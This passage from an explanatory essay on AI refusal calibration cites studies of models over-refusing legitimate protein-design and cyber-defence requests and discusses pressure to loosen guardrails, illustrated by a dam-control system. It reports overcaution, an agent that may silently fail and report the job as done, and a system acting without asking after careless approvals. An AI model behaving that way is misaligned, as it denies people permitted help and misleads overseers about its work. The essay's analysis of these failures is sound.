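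A model that refuses more often does not necessarily judge risk better. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) gave 19 models the same 141 questions about protein design, in matched groups that differed only in how dangerous the biological target was. Refusal rates ranged from 0.1 to 94.6 per cent. Grok 4.20 was the best at distinguishing dangerous targets from benign ones, but it had only the seventh-highest refusal rate.

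Refusing to help with cyber defence can leave someone exposed to an attack. In *Defensive Refusal Bias*, Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026) studied 2,390 requests from students defending live computer systems in a competition. Three models from 2024 refused or deflected 12.2 per cent of the requests overall, and 43.8 per cent of those asking for help making a system harder to attack. They refused 21.8 per cent of requests that mentioned the student's authorisation, compared with 11.6 per cent of the others. A student can reword a request, but Campbell and colleagues warn that an autonomous agent may fail silently and report the job as done.

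### Pressure to loosen

People who keep running into needless refusals look for ways around them. *AI Safety as Denial-of-Service for Defenders* (Campbell, 2026) describes defenders who quietly work around the tools meant to help them. Companies respond to the same frustration, and according to Weidener and colleagues, they now compete openly on how rarely their models refuse harmless requests.

A Bayesian guardrail would probably face this pressure too, and its settings cannot separate false alarms from real ones. At the dam, raising α from 0.0005 to 0.04 would let the operator flush the fish ladder, but it would also weaken the protection against heavy silt. If the heavy-silt theory is true and has a posterior of 0.05, the upper bound on the chance that it ever drops out of the plausible set would rise from 1 to 80 per cent. The operator would notice within a day that the fish ladder was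 working, but might not notice the weaker protection until a flood.

At least α and the refusal threshold are explicit numbers, so an auditor can see when someone changes them.

An agent that defers to humans is most useful when its doubt matches the evidence, so a company that measured usefulness properly would have no reason to make its agent overconfident. But customers notice every interruption and seldom notice a mistake that a question prevented, so a company that judges usefulness by their complaints may still make its agent ask too few questions.

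An operator can also make the system defer less without changing any setting, by approving plans without reading them. The system still treats each approval as evidence of what residents want, so after one careless approval it may open the gates before the next storm without asking.
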